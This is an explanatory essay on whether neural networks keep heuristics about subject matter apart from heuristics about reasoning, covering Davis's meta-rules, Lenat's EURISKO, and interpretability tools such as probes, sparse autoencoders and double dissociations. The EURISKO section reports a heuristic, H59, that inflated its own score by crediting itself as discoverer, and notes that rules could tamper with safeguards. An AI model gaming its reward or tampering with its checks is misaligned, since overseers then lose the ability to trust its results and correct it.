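# Whether neural networks keep heuristics about the world apart from heuristics about how to reason

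## What is the difference between a heuristic about the world and a heuristic about how to reason?

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that usually helps but isn't guaranteed to. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learn many heuristics from the examples they train on. Some are about the subject matter of a task, such as numbers, chess positions or capital cities. Others seem to be about the reasoning itself, such as when to check an answer or when to drop a method that isn't working. It is an open question whether a network keeps the two kinds apart internally, or whether everything it has learned forms one web in which each part influences the others.

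Take a language model (a neural network that works by continuing text) and ask it for 17 × 24. Several rules would help. Flying Colours Maths' *Why 17 × 24 isn't 568*, a blog post about this very sum, goes through four of them:

- 17 is a bit less than 20 and 24 is a bit more, so the answer is somewhere near 20 × 20 = 400.
- The last digits give 7 × 4 = 28, so the answer ends in 8.
- 24 is a multiple of 3, so the answer is too, and its digits must add up to a multiple of 3.
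- 24 is 6 × 4, and 6 × 17 is 102, so the answer is 102 × 4 = 408.

All four are about numbers. They are object-level heuristics, which means heuristics about the subject matter of a task. Someone might object that the last-digit rule is no rule of thumb, since it never fails. It never fails about the last digit, but it is a weak guide to the whole answer: the wrong answer 568 passes it. (568 does fail the test for multiples of 3, because its digits add up to 19.)

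The blog took 568 from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used the same problem to describe how slow, effortful thinking feels. In *Of 2 Minds*, Kahneman says people see at once that they could solve the problem and feel free to decide whether to bother. If they do, they recall a procedure they learned at school. They have to keep track of where they are and where they are going as they carry it out, and very little of this whole process is about 17 or 24.

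A model could also have rules about how to reason. It might work in steps when an answer doesn't come straight from memory, look for a factor that makes the calculation easier before starting long multiplication, or run a quick check after several steps and stop if the result passes. These rules are meta-level heuristics, which cover what method to use, whether to check, when to stop and how to make a new heuristic. The two kinds of heuristic constantly depend on each other. For example, the meta-level heuristic "compare the last digit once you've finished" is useless without an object-level heuristic such as "the answer ends in 8".

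### Choosing, monitoring and generating

Psychologists made this distinction long before anyone applied it to language models. Nelson and Narens (1990) divided human cognition into an object level and a meta-level, terms they took from the mathematician David Hilbert, and connected the two through monitoring and control. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive Aspects of Memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam. She reads the material, relates it to what she already remembers and tries to memorise it. At the same time, she monitors how well this is going and changes her approach when she needs to.

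A meta-level heuristic can be used to choose a method. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a leading cardiologist who has two sensible rules, "trust your judgment" and "trust knowledgeable experts". A junior colleague knows more about the patient's history than she does, so the rules conflict, and neither determines which to follow.

Another job is monitoring one's own knowledge or progress. In the multiplication example, that means the model noticing that it can't simply recall the product, or that the running total has drifted far from 400. Johnson and colleagues call for monitoring outcomes because a good rule can fail when conditions change, and the reasoner then has to catch the absurd result.

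Meta-level heuristics can also generate new heuristics. Suppose a model often encounters multiples of 17 and has a habit of looking for multiples near a round number. It finds that 6 × 17 = 102, and can then use this to multiply 17 by 12, 18 or 24. This new trick is object-level, while the habit that produced it is meta-level. Psychologists' division into monitoring and control doesn't list generation separately, but the idea is familiar to people who write software for scheduling and routing problems. They call a method that handles other heuristics a "hyper-heuristic". *HeurAgenix* (2025), which applies language models to such problems, describes two main sorts. Selection hyper-heuristics pick a rule from a fixed set based on the current state of the problem, and generation hyper-heuristics build new rules out of elementary operations.

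There is no obvious reason why a system that does one of these jobs must do the others. A network might judge fairly well what it knows but be unable to invent a method, so evidence about monitoring shouldn't count as evidence about generating.

### A definition by input and output

"About the reasoning" is a vague phrase, and a more precise test looks only at a rule's input and output. Leon Lang gave one in a comment on *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), a forum post by johnswentworth on processes that can take in any problem from a wide class and return a plan. On Lang's account, a heuristic takes in a problem and returns either a solution or an easier problem, while a meta-heuristic takes in a problem and returns a heuristic.

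In route planning, the rule "ignore everything except the straight-line distance to the destination" is a heuristic because it turns a hard problem into an easy one. A general procedure for dropping constraints from problems is a meta-heuristic, and it could have produced the straight-line rule.

Lang's test settles some cases that the looser wording leaves vague. A rule that turns 17 × 24 into 17 × 6 × 4 is an ordinary object-level heuristic because it takes in a problem and returns an easier one, even though splitting a hard product into parts sounds like advice about reasoning. A rule that takes in a product and selects splitting as the method is meta-level because it returns a heuristic.

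The test also fails to cover monitoring, because "how sure am I of this?" takes in the state of a piece of reasoning and returns a degree of confidence rather than a heuristic. It still seems better to count monitoring as meta-level, as the psychologists do, and to use Lang's definition for choosing and generating heuristics, where it works well.

An operation can be general without being meta-level. Some computations, such as copying an item from one place to another or putting a list in order, work the same way whatever their content. These content-general operations can have nothing to do with choosing a method or deciding when to stop. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025), a catalogue of the elements of reasoning in people and language models, makes a similar distinction, listing "meta-cognitive controls" and "reasoning operations" under separate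 headings.

### Two programs that settled the matter in opposite ways

Before neural networks took over the field, AI researchers mostly wrote their programs' knowledge as explicit rules, an approach called symbolic AI. In such a program, the programmer can decide whether to keep rules about reasoning separate from the other rules. Around 1980, one researcher separated them and another did not, and both programs ran.

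Davis (1980), in *Meta-Rules*, put heuristics about how to reason in a separate layer. He was worried about saturation, his term for when a program has so many applicable rules at any moment that it can't try them all. His program TEIRESIAS worked with MYCIN, a medical diagnosis system, but he used stock-market examples so that more readers could follow. One object-level rule, RULE027, is roughly this: if the investment is long-term and should be low-risk, and the economy is heading for a recession, then Pacific Gas and Electric is a likely choice, with a strength of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. METARULE001 is about other rules. If the index of leading economic indicators has been climbing steadily for several months, then any rule with a coming recession among its conditions probably won't be useful, also with a strength of 0.7.

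To pick a stock, the program first collects every rule that draws a conclusion about stocks. Before trying any of them, it runs any meta-rules attached to the same goal. These draw conclusions about the rules on the list, such as that one is unlikely to help or that some should be tried before others. The program sorts the list accordingly, deletes a rule only if it is certain to be useless, and then starts trying the rules that remain. With the index rising, RULE027 moves towards the end of the list.

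Davis gives a good reason not to add "and the index has not been rising" to RULE027 itself. With that extra condition, the rule would always fail while the index was going up, and the program could never detect a recession at such a time. A rising index makes RULE027 a poor use of effort for now, but it doesn't make the rule false. Davis compares this to a doctor who sees a ten-year-old with sudden stomach pain and looks into appendicitis first, though a rare metabolic disorder could be the cause. A program that stores whether a rule is valid and whether it is worth trying in the same place will make mistakes. This is probably the best practical argument for keeping the two levels apart.

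Still, meta-rules differed little from ordinary rules. They had the same syntax, with a few additions, and the same inference engine (the part of the program that applies rules) ran both. Only their content made them meta-rules, and that content did not have to be general. METARULE001, for example, is full of stock-market lore. Meta-rules were also never really tested. Davis and his colleagues wrote only about a dozen, at a time when MYCIN was small enough to try all its ordinary rules anyway, and he admits that the mechanism was something of "a solution looking for a problem". In a footnote, he allows that the distinction may be "somewhat artificial" and defends it only as an aid to thinking.

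Lenat (1980), in *The Nature of Heuristics*, saw no need to separate meta-heuristics from object-level heuristics, arguing that both can have the same form and run on the same interpreter. One of his examples is a rule for making a complicated thing more specialised: find the component that uses the most resources and replace it with several specialised versions. The rule applies to a laboratory procedure, a mathematical function or a heuristic, and Lenat wondered whether it applies to itself.

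Lenat (1983) made no distinction between rules and metarules in EURISKO, a program for discovering new concepts and heuristics in fields from number theory to microchip design. He gives two reasons. First, if the program treats heuristics as one more thing to study, it can apply its heuristics to themselves without extra machinery. Second, he thought a new category should add some ability, clarity or power, and that a separate category for metarules did not.

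EURISKO had a rule to the effect that if an operator has often succeeded, it is worth trying to generalise it. Heuristics counted as operators, so the rule applied to a heuristic called H12, which had often succeeded. The program made a looser version of H12 by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant much more often, but it never actually was. EURISKO deleted it and wrote some new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, including one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. The program had learned something about making heuristics with the same machinery it used to learn about numbers.

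The uniform design didn't work at first. Lenat's earlier attempts to let heuristics modify one another gave terrible results, because each heuristic's conditions and actions sat in big blocks of code where almost any change broke something. Results improved once he cut the average piece from about 60 lines to 3 and gave each piece a labelled slot. On his account, then, the failures came largely from how the rules were written, not from the lack of a separate layer.

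Two other episodes suggest that a line between levels can appear in a system that starts without one, for reasons such as running time or security that have little to do with logic. EURISKO eventually marked off the rules that could operate on other rules, and it kept the grouping because it had found that metarules took far longer to run on rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat reports this as unfortunate for his philosophy, though he adds that every metarule could still run at both levels. In the other episode, H59, one of the first heuristics that EURISKO made, quickly reached nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Since the rules had access to all of EURISKO's code, they could tamper with any safeguard written in it, so Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" that the rest of the system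 could not modify. These are anecdotes from a single program, whose author also weeded out bad heuristics by hand.

EURISKO also shows something that Davis's layers obscure, which is that a rule is meta-level only in relation to what it is working on. When the program worked on H12, H12 was the subject matter, and the rule about generalising successful operators was a rule about that subject. A rule can therefore be meta-level in one task and object-level in another.

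### Why neural networks are harder

Both men could read a rule directly. Davis's program also did this, using a function called MENTIONS to search each rule's code for the term that stood for a coming recession. A neural network has no such list of rules to read.

A network turns its input into numbers and does a very long series of simple calculations on them. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Training sets the weights through a huge number of small adjustments that each improve the output slightly, and they normally stay fixed afterward. The network uses the same weights for a question about 17 × 24 as for one about the French Revolution. Large language models have billions of weights or more.

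Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every question. As a rough comparison, the weights are like a person's long-term knowledge, and the activations are like her current thoughts.

A neural network calculates in stages called layers. Each layer takes in activations from earlier layers and passes new ones on, and a large language model has dozens of layers or more. These layers are unlike the layer of meta-rules in Davis's program, because each is a step in the calculation and need not hold only one kind of knowledge.

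The activations at one point in a network form a long list of numbers, which gives a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in that space that stands for something recognisable. For example, one direction might stand for "this number ends in 8", and the activations would lie further along it when the network is processing such a number. A feature is usually spread over many individual activations, each of which usually contributes to many other features.

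A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that together carry out one computation. For example, a circuit might include some parts that detect that one number ends in 7 and the other in 4, and further parts that combine these into "the product ends in 8". A circuit is about the closest thing a network has to one of Davis's rules, but researchers have to discover it by experiment and label it themselves.

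A base model is a language model trained only to predict what comes next in a text. A thinking model is a base model that further training has led to write out a long stretch of reasoning before it answers. This reasoning is full of phrases such as "let me check that", which look very much like meta-level heuristics at work.

The two kinds of heuristic may not be distinct in a neural network. A base model is trained to predict text, including many worked solutions in which a check often follows a long calculation. For predicting text, "writers tend to check at this point" is a fact about the subject matter, like the fact that 7 × 4 ends in 8. As part of doing the arithmetic, the same learned habit is a rule about when to check. A programmer who had written the rule could say what it was for, but the model learned it in training, which did not label it.

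Researchers also lack a full inventory of what they might find. The forum essay *Searching for Search* said there was very little idea of what kinds of algorithm to expect in a trained network, and that even "search", which sounds clear enough, is hard to define beyond the standard examples. "A heuristic about how to reason" is surely no easier to recognise in a network. The output alone can't show whether a network keeps the two kinds of heuristic apart, because one organised like Davis's program and one organised like Lenat's could both answer 408, with the same check written out on the way. The evidence has to come from inside the network or from what happens when someone interferes with its parts.

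## What would show that a network keeps the two apart?

An experiment might find a real division inside a network that isn't the one between object-level and meta-level heuristics. That division is easily confused with two others, the one between narrow and general rules and the one between facts and procedures. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is narrow, a fact and object-level, while "Check your answer before you give it" is general, a procedure and meta-level. A study that compares only these two kinds of heuristic can't show which of the three differences it has found.

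### Narrow or general, fact or procedure, object-level or meta-level

In *Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes precisely between narrow and general steps in a computation. He calls a step content-specific if it is reliable only because of the particular things it is about. Going straight from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is content-specific because it relies on the fact that dogs bark, which tells us nothing about parrots. Going from "all sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is different, because the step would work the same way with robins. Shea calls this second kind "non-content-specific", which means the same as "content-general".

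The inference about Abe is very general, but its conclusion is about a bird. It doesn't pick a method, keep track of progress or produce a new heuristic, so it is object-level. Shea's main example from AI is also object-level. It is a program that stores a record of every situation it meets, for instance in a video game. In a new situation, the program measures how similar the situation is to each stored one and uses the closest matches to estimate how well each possible move will turn out. The similarity calculation never changes, and all its results are about the game.

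A rule can also be meta-level and narrow. Davis's METARULE001 was a rule about other rules, but it was useful only for the stock market.

The contrast between facts and procedures cuts across the other two. Long multiplication is a procedure, but it is object-level because it takes in a problem and returns a solution, while "long calculations go wrong more often than short ones" is a fact about reasoning. The contrast is also blurry in a neural network, where a fact can take the form of a small procedure. Shea points out that a network can store the information that dogs bark simply as a tendency to move from "dog" to "barks".

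All eight combinations are possible:

| | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|
| Object-level fact | Canberra is the capital of Australia | If one thing is bigger than another, the other is smaller |
| Object-level procedure | To multiply by 25, divide by 4 and multiply by 100 | Put the items in order of size, whatever they are |
| Meta-level fact | My answers to sums with a 17 in them are often wrong | Long calculations go wrong more often than short ones |
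| Meta-level procedure | Double-check sums with a 17 in them | Check your answer before you give it |

The most useful comparisons are between entries that differ in only one respect. The trick for multiplying by 25 and the habit of double-checking sums that contain a 17 are both narrow procedures about arithmetic, so if a network treats them differently, the difference in level is a plausible reason. Comparing facts about capital cities with general advice about checking can't support that conclusion, because they also differ in subject and in how general they are.

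### Four grades of separation

"Apart" has several meanings too. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes, the steps it follows and the physical parts that carry them out. A cash register, for example, computes sums, might do so by adding decimal digits and carrying, and might be built from cogs or silicon chips. Object-level and meta-level heuristics could be apart in what they compute but still run on the same parts of a network.

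A claim that a network separates them therefore needs to say how. There are four grades, roughly from weak to strong:

- The two kinds are distinguishable if the activations show which of them is at work.
- They are separately adjustable if someone can change either one and leave the other as it was.
- They are separately stored if they occupy different weights.
- One of them is transferable if someone can move it to another task or another model and it still works.

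The order is only rough. For example, a direction in activation space that triggers checking in one model might also trigger it in a second, even though each model uses the same weights for checking and for arithmetic.

### Tools for each grade

Researchers usually test whether two things are distinguishable in a network by training a probe, a small classifier, on the network's activations. Here, they would collect thousands of moments from a model's written reasoning and label each one "recalling something about numbers" or "deciding what to do next". The probe would learn to predict the label from the activations at that moment. If it does well on new examples, the activations contain information that distinguishes the two.

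A probe that can tell the two apart is weak evidence, because activations differ whenever inputs differ. A probe could just as easily tell questions about France from questions about chemistry. It might also learn to detect the word "wait" instead of a decision to change course. More seriously, a probe can succeed on activations that have no effect on the network's output, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a parallel from the brain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Neuroscientists can read an object's category from activity across much of a person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

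A probe also finds only what the researcher trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because nobody has to define "meta-level" in advance. It is a small network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, which it also learns. The researcher then looks at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and gives the feature a label, such as "about to check a result".

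The rewriting loses a lot, though. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% as much computing power. The features also depend on the autoencoder's training text. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them. An autoencoder trained on text with little long reasoning could easily miss a feature for abandoning a method.

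To show that the two kinds of heuristic can be adjusted separately, researchers have to intervene on the network. One way is to add a steering vector, a direction that makes a behaviour more or less likely, to the network's activations. A simple way to make one is to average the activations from moments when a model checks its work and subtract the average from moments when it doesn't. Researchers then add the difference while the model works on something new. If the model checks more often and knows just as much as before, they still need to show that they can change what it knows without affecting its checking.

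Ablation means removing or blanking a part of the network to see what fails. Patching means replacing an activation with the one from another prompt. For example, researchers can run a model on "the capital of Italy is", copy an activation into its run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Patching finds the parts that carry the difference between the prompts, but it misses what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

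These methods can show that a part matters without showing what it does, and an ablation can make a part look more or less important than it is. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region immediately impaired the birds' singing, while permanent damage to the same region impaired it only temporarily. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions downstream. In a neural network, an ablated part can look less important than it is because later parts partly make up for it, by an amount that varies with the input.

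An attribution graph maps how a network got from a prompt to its answer, showing which features contributed to which others and estimating how strongly. This could reveal whether a "check this" feature affects number features, is affected by them, or both. But the graph covers only one prompt, inherits any faults in the features, and describes a simplified stand-in for the network. Researchers still have to confirm the important links by steering or ablation.

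Separate storage is a claim about weights, but the tools above mostly deal with activations. As Sharkey and colleagues note, a sparse autoencoder breaks up the inputs and outputs of the network's mechanisms, but not the mechanisms themselves. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves into pieces that add up to the original weights, so that the network needs only a few pieces for any one input. If the model needed some pieces for choosing methods and others for recalling facts, that would be good evidence of separate storage. However, the decomposition could produce different pieces if it measured simplicity differently. Another approach sorts weights by how sharply the model's errors rise when those weights change.

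Researchers can also compare a model before and after training, for example by subtracting the weights of a base model from those of the thinking model made from it. The difference shows what the training changed, but not where the base model stores its knowledge or whether the changed weights serve only one purpose. Training might make a model check its work more often by slightly adjusting weights that also store facts.

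To test whether a heuristic transfers, a researcher could derive a steering vector that makes a model check its work on arithmetic and try it on legal questions, or take the vector from a thinking model and add it to a base model. One experiment on reasoning training went further and built hybrids of the two kinds of model. Even when a transfer succeeds, the vector may only have triggered a habit the receiving model already had. A failed transfer may just mean that the two models represent the same thing in different directions. It helps to try a random vector of the same length, and to find out what the receiving model can do with ordinary prompting.

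### A worked double dissociation

The best-known evidence for separate parts is the double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain damage. Damage to part A harms task X but not task Y, while damage to part B harms Y but not X.

Suppose someone suspects that part A of a language model holds facts and part B chooses methods. They give the model two tests, a fact quiz and a method-choice task. The quiz asks about things like capitals and dates. Each question in the method-choice task gives a problem and four workable methods, and asks which takes the fewest steps. Every question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The numbers below are invented.

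| Invented scores (% correct) | Fact quiz | Method choice |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 90 | 84 |
| A removed | 50 | 82 |
| B removed | 88 | 46 |
| Both removed | 48 | 30 |

Removing A costs 40 points on the fact quiz and 2 on method choice. Removing B costs 2 points and 38 points.

Half of this pattern would be weak evidence that the network keeps the two apart. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, compare it to someone with a damaged knee who can walk but can't run. Both activities use the knee, but running demands more of it. If the researcher had removed only B, method choice might have suffered because it is the harder task.

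Even a double dissociation can mislead if one network has more damage than the other. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* explains how two tasks that share a single resource can produce something like a double dissociation. For example, light damage might leave a network with 80% on facts and 60% on methods, while heavy damage leaves 20% and 40%. The first network does better on facts than on methods and the second does the reverse, even though both tasks use the same resource. This case differs from a true double dissociation because the lightly damaged network does better on both tasks. In the table, the network without B is 38 points ahead on facts and the network without A is 36 points ahead on methods, so a single scale of damage can't explain the scores.

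The last row shows something that the single removals hide. If the two parts act independently, the losses from removing them should add up. The interaction term measures any departure from this:

interaction = (both removed) − (A removed) − (B removed) + (intact)

For the fact quiz, this is 48 − 50 − 88 + 90 = 0. For method choice, it is 30 − 82 − 46 + 84 = −14, so removing both parts lowers the score by 14 points more than the two separate losses combined. Removing A lowers the method-choice score by only 2 points when B is present, but by 16 when B has already been removed. A therefore seems able to partly fill in for B.

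Hu and colleagues describe a real case of this in mice. Each half of a mouse's brain has a region that prepares upcoming movements. When experimenters briefly silenced this region on one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't recover before the mouse had to move. Either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side at a time could not have shown.

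A positive interaction would mean that removing both parts reduces performance less than expected from removing each one alone. This happens when two parts work in series, because removing either one already disrupts the computation that depends on both.

Scores can't go above 100% or much below guessing, and both limits distort the interaction. Suppose the intact network gets 90% on the fact quiz and removing either part lowers the score by 40 points. If the losses added up, the score without both parts would be 10%, but guessing keeps it at about 25%. The interaction is then 25 − 50 − 50 + 90 = 15, so the parts seem to work in series even though they are independent.

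At the other end, the quiz may be so easy that the network has more ability than it needs. Say it has 130 units of ability, each worth a point, and needs only 100 for a perfect score. Removing either part takes away 30 units, and the score stays at 100%. Removing both takes away 60, and the score falls to 70%. The interaction is 70 − 100 − 100 + 100 = −30. Each removal takes away the same 30 units whether or not the other part is there, even though the negative interaction makes it look as if one part fills in for the other.

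Questions of medium difficulty help with both problems, as does measuring how strongly the network favours the right answer instead of just counting right answers. Bullinaria did something similar by tracking the total input to each output unit before the network converted it to a number between 0 and 1. He could then see damage pushing an item towards failure before its answer changed. But an interaction that is zero on one scale can be non-zero on another, so a small interaction is only weak evidence.

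### Double dissociations without modules

In *Double dissociation without modularity*, Plaut (1995) produced a double dissociation between reading concrete words and reading abstract words in a network with no separate part for either task. The network read words aloud by way of their meanings. Brain-damaged patients show the same pattern. According to Bullinaria, one patient could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while another could read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones.

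The network had learned to read 40 words. It turned a word's letters into a pattern across 98 units that represented aspects of meaning, then turned that pattern into sounds. Extra "clean-up" units shifted an imprecise pattern towards a meaning the network had learned. Cutting connections from the letters mainly impaired its reading of abstract words, while cutting those to the clean-up units mainly impaired its reading of concrete words.

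This happened because concrete words had more aspects of meaning, which let them make better use of the clean-up units. Abstract words relied more on the direct route from the letters, though all the words used both. As *Commentary on Thomas* points out, the standard reasoning about brain damage would have led to the wrong conclusion that concrete and abstract words had separate modules.

The same thing could happen with facts and methods. If recalling a fact involves a richer pattern of activations than choosing a method, removing a part that sharpens rich patterns will lower performance on the fact quiz more, even if that part contains no facts.

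Malharin and colleagues repeated the core result in a simpler network that went directly from letters to meaning. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each and removed between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meaning, most of the 100 networks became worse at abstract words, but at every level of damage some became worse at concrete words instead. Damage to the connections among the meaning units produced only the deficit in concrete words. This suggests that some division of labour had emerged even in this simpler network.

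Researchers who study patients often have to rely on a few striking cases. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues that such cases may just be the two tails of a bell curve, and shows how they can arise in a network with a single mechanism. This should be less of a problem for language model researchers, who can damage a thousand copies of the same model and report the full distribution of results. A difference between two averages is much stronger evidence than one dramatic pair of ablations.

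Bullinaria doesn't think Plaut's result undermines the method. He argues that many apparent double dissociations come from using networks that are too small, where a single unit can matter so much that it behaves like a module. He compared networks with 30 and 100 units between input and output. In the smaller one, many individual contributions to an output were larger than the total, because others cancelled them out, so removing one could change the answer completely. This was rare in the larger one. He and Chater found that double dissociations turned into single ones as networks grew. Bullinaria accepts that the two damaged places in Plaut's network contributed differently to the two kinds of word, and thinks the dispute is mostly over whether to call them modules, a word he would prefer people to stop using.

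Large language models have plenty of units, but the problem could return if researchers ablate a few features picked because each one matters a lot.

Bullinaria also concedes that a large network without modules can still show a strong double dissociation if the two tasks differ both in how regular they are and in how often they came up in training. This seems more worrying for the comparison of facts and methods. Networks learn regular items sooner than exceptions and frequent items sooner than rare ones, and what they learn sooner tends to survive more damage. In his simulations, a twentyfold difference in frequency was enough for common exceptions to overtake rare regular items.

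The name of a little-known capital city is a rare and arbitrary fact, while "check your answer" is common advice that applies almost everywhere. A fair test would therefore include very common facts and unusual methods. If the double dissociation depends on how common an item is, rather than on whether it concerns the world or reasoning, it isn't evidence that the network keeps meta-level heuristics separate.

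Failing to find a clear double dissociation also isn't good evidence that a network mixes the two. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system whose design was known, and argues in its abstract that double dissociations in a modular system typically won't reveal its modules. The psychologist Chater concludes that double dissociation can't be a general rule for discovering structure, and that each case has to be judged on its merits alongside other evidence. This seems right. The invented table would be quite persuasive if someone had predicted it from an account of what A and B do, but much less so if it were the best of several hundred pairs of ablations.

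### Features that change from one run to the next

A different problem with sparse autoencoders is that training one twice can give two different lists of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

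To compare two lists, they paired each feature in one with a feature in the other so as to make the average similarity as high as possible. They did this once with the directions the autoencoders used to detect features and once with the directions used to write them back. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction.

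Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 features each shared 30%. Even with nine autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Some unmatched features looked sensible, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

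An older autoencoder design was more stable than the newer one used for these figures. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with longer lists of features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't be treated as a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

Suppose an autoencoder finds forty features that look like "decide on a method", all distinct from the features for numbers. Another run might find twenty-five, or mix some of them with arithmetic. So the division in the first run could come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

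Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a new run, and found that the stable features carried most of the information that mattered for reconstructing activations and predicting text. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

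Even the unstable features reflected something real. A group of directions can span a region of activation space, as two lines span a flat sheet of paper. Different pairs of lines can span the same sheet, and two autoencoders can likewise find the same region but divide it into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data for which they knew the true features.

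This suggests comparing regions instead of counting features. If the region involved in choosing methods is much the same in every run and barely overlaps with the region for numbers, the two kinds of heuristic are probably distinguishable. Checking an autoencoder's performance can't replace repeating the run, because autoencoders can behave alike without having the same features, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions.

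### Several circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar weakness. To find one, researchers usually choose a task, ablate or patch the network's parts and connections, and keep those that affect performance. They then check whether the circuit behaves like the whole network, includes anything unnecessary, or leaves out anything important.

A search that deletes everything the network can do without may find different circuits depending on where it starts. Suppose a network has two routes to the last digit of 17 × 24, and either is enough. The search will keep one and delete the other. If the remaining route happens to include a checking step, it will look as though the network relies on checking.

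Sharkey and colleagues list cases in which different approaches to the same phenomenon led to different explanations. They also report that a circuit can match a network well on average but badly on individual inputs, and that how good the match seems depends on the ablation method. People also tend to see familiar procedures in networks. One small network learned addition in which the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. A person might do this by carrying digits, but the network used a method based on waves, which researchers understood only afterwards.

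*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there is one correct way to divide up a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without having to decide which is the real level. On this view, researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them explain, predict and change what the network does.

If Williams and colleagues are right, whether a network keeps the two apart may depend on how we divide it up. That is a serious problem for claims about which features or circuits a network really has, but it seems less serious for the claim that the two kinds of heuristic can be adjusted separately. If someone finds one way to change how a model chooses methods without affecting what it knows, and another way to change what it knows without affecting how it chooses methods, then both changes are possible, even if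 someone else would divide the network differently. A failure to find such changes is harder to interpret, because someone using a better division might have found them.

Hu and colleagues propose treating the choice of unit, whether a neuron, a feature or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test, and then looking for what stays the same when conditions change. They cite studies in which the steps of an algorithm remained fairly constant across training stages and model sizes, although different components carried them out. Similarly, a division between heuristics about the world and heuristics about how to reason would be more believable if it appeared across several random seeds and ablation methods, even if the exact components differed each time.

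The methods could also be tested on networks whose workings are already known. Sharkey and colleagues describe tools that turn a simple program into the weights of a network that carries it out exactly. Researchers could use these tools on two small programs that give the same answers, one with its meta-rules in a separate layer, like Davis's, and one with all its rules in a single pool, like Lenat's. A method that can't distinguish the two resulting networks would be of little use on a language model.

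## Is there a theoretical reason to expect the separation?

Trained networks should tend to organise heuristics in ways that work better or are easier for training to find. Several people have used this idea to predict networks' internal structure, and they disagree about what training favours. They mostly write about search rather than meta-level heuristics, but the subjects overlap because a search that handles many kinds of problem needs some way to get the right heuristics for each.

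### Why searching might be simpler than storing the answers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) describes two ways a network can come to give good answers. Training can tune rules that give good answers straight away, or the trained network can search for an answer whenever a problem comes up. Noughts and crosses has simple rules for perfect play, so a network would gain nothing by searching. Searching makes more sense in a varied environment, where most situations are new and the network can't wait for more training.

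The paper has a toy model of this choice. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of candidates. Suppose training can supply P bits in total, and there are N tasks that each need a completely different approach. A network that can do x bits of searching per task costs f(x) bits to produce, and training spreads whatever is left evenly over the tasks. Each task then gets

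(P − f(x)) / N + x

As an invented example, let P be 1,000, and let search use 400 of that and add 10 bits to each task. With 10 tasks, a network that doesn't search gets 1,000 / 10 = 100 bits per task, while one that does gets 600 / 10 + 10 = 70. With 100 tasks, the network without search gets 10 and the one with it gets 16. Searching gives more bits per task once there are more than 40 tasks, because it uses the same 400 however many tasks there are.

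The paper states that the model makes many questionable simplifications. The most important one here is the assumption that tasks have nothing in common. Real tasks share a lot. For example, the rule for the last digit of a product helps with every multiplication, so training doesn't have to start again for each new pair of numbers. If a modest number of such rules covers most of a network's tasks, the case for search is much weaker.

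A second argument in the paper applies even when a network is trained on a single task. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a search can be simpler than the answer it finds. For example, a procedure for solving any maze can be shorter than the directions through one long maze, which have to list every turn. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if it only saw one.

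### A general way of making heuristics

John Wentworth, who posts as johnswentworth, developed this compactness argument in his 2022 post on general-purpose search. His version goes roughly like this:

1. A network that meets a wide variety of problems has to be general to do well.
2. Training favours compact solutions, meaning ones that need few weights.
3. It should therefore prefer a few general parts to many specialised ones.
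4. A reusable search, together with a general way of making heuristics for it, is a compact way to be general.

The second step rests on counting. If a solution depends on only some of the weights, the others can take any value without spoiling it. More settings of the network then produce that solution, so training is more likely to find one. In a network with 1,000 weights that can each take ten values, a solution that fixes 100 weights leaves 10^900 possible settings, while one that fixes 900 leaves only 10^100.

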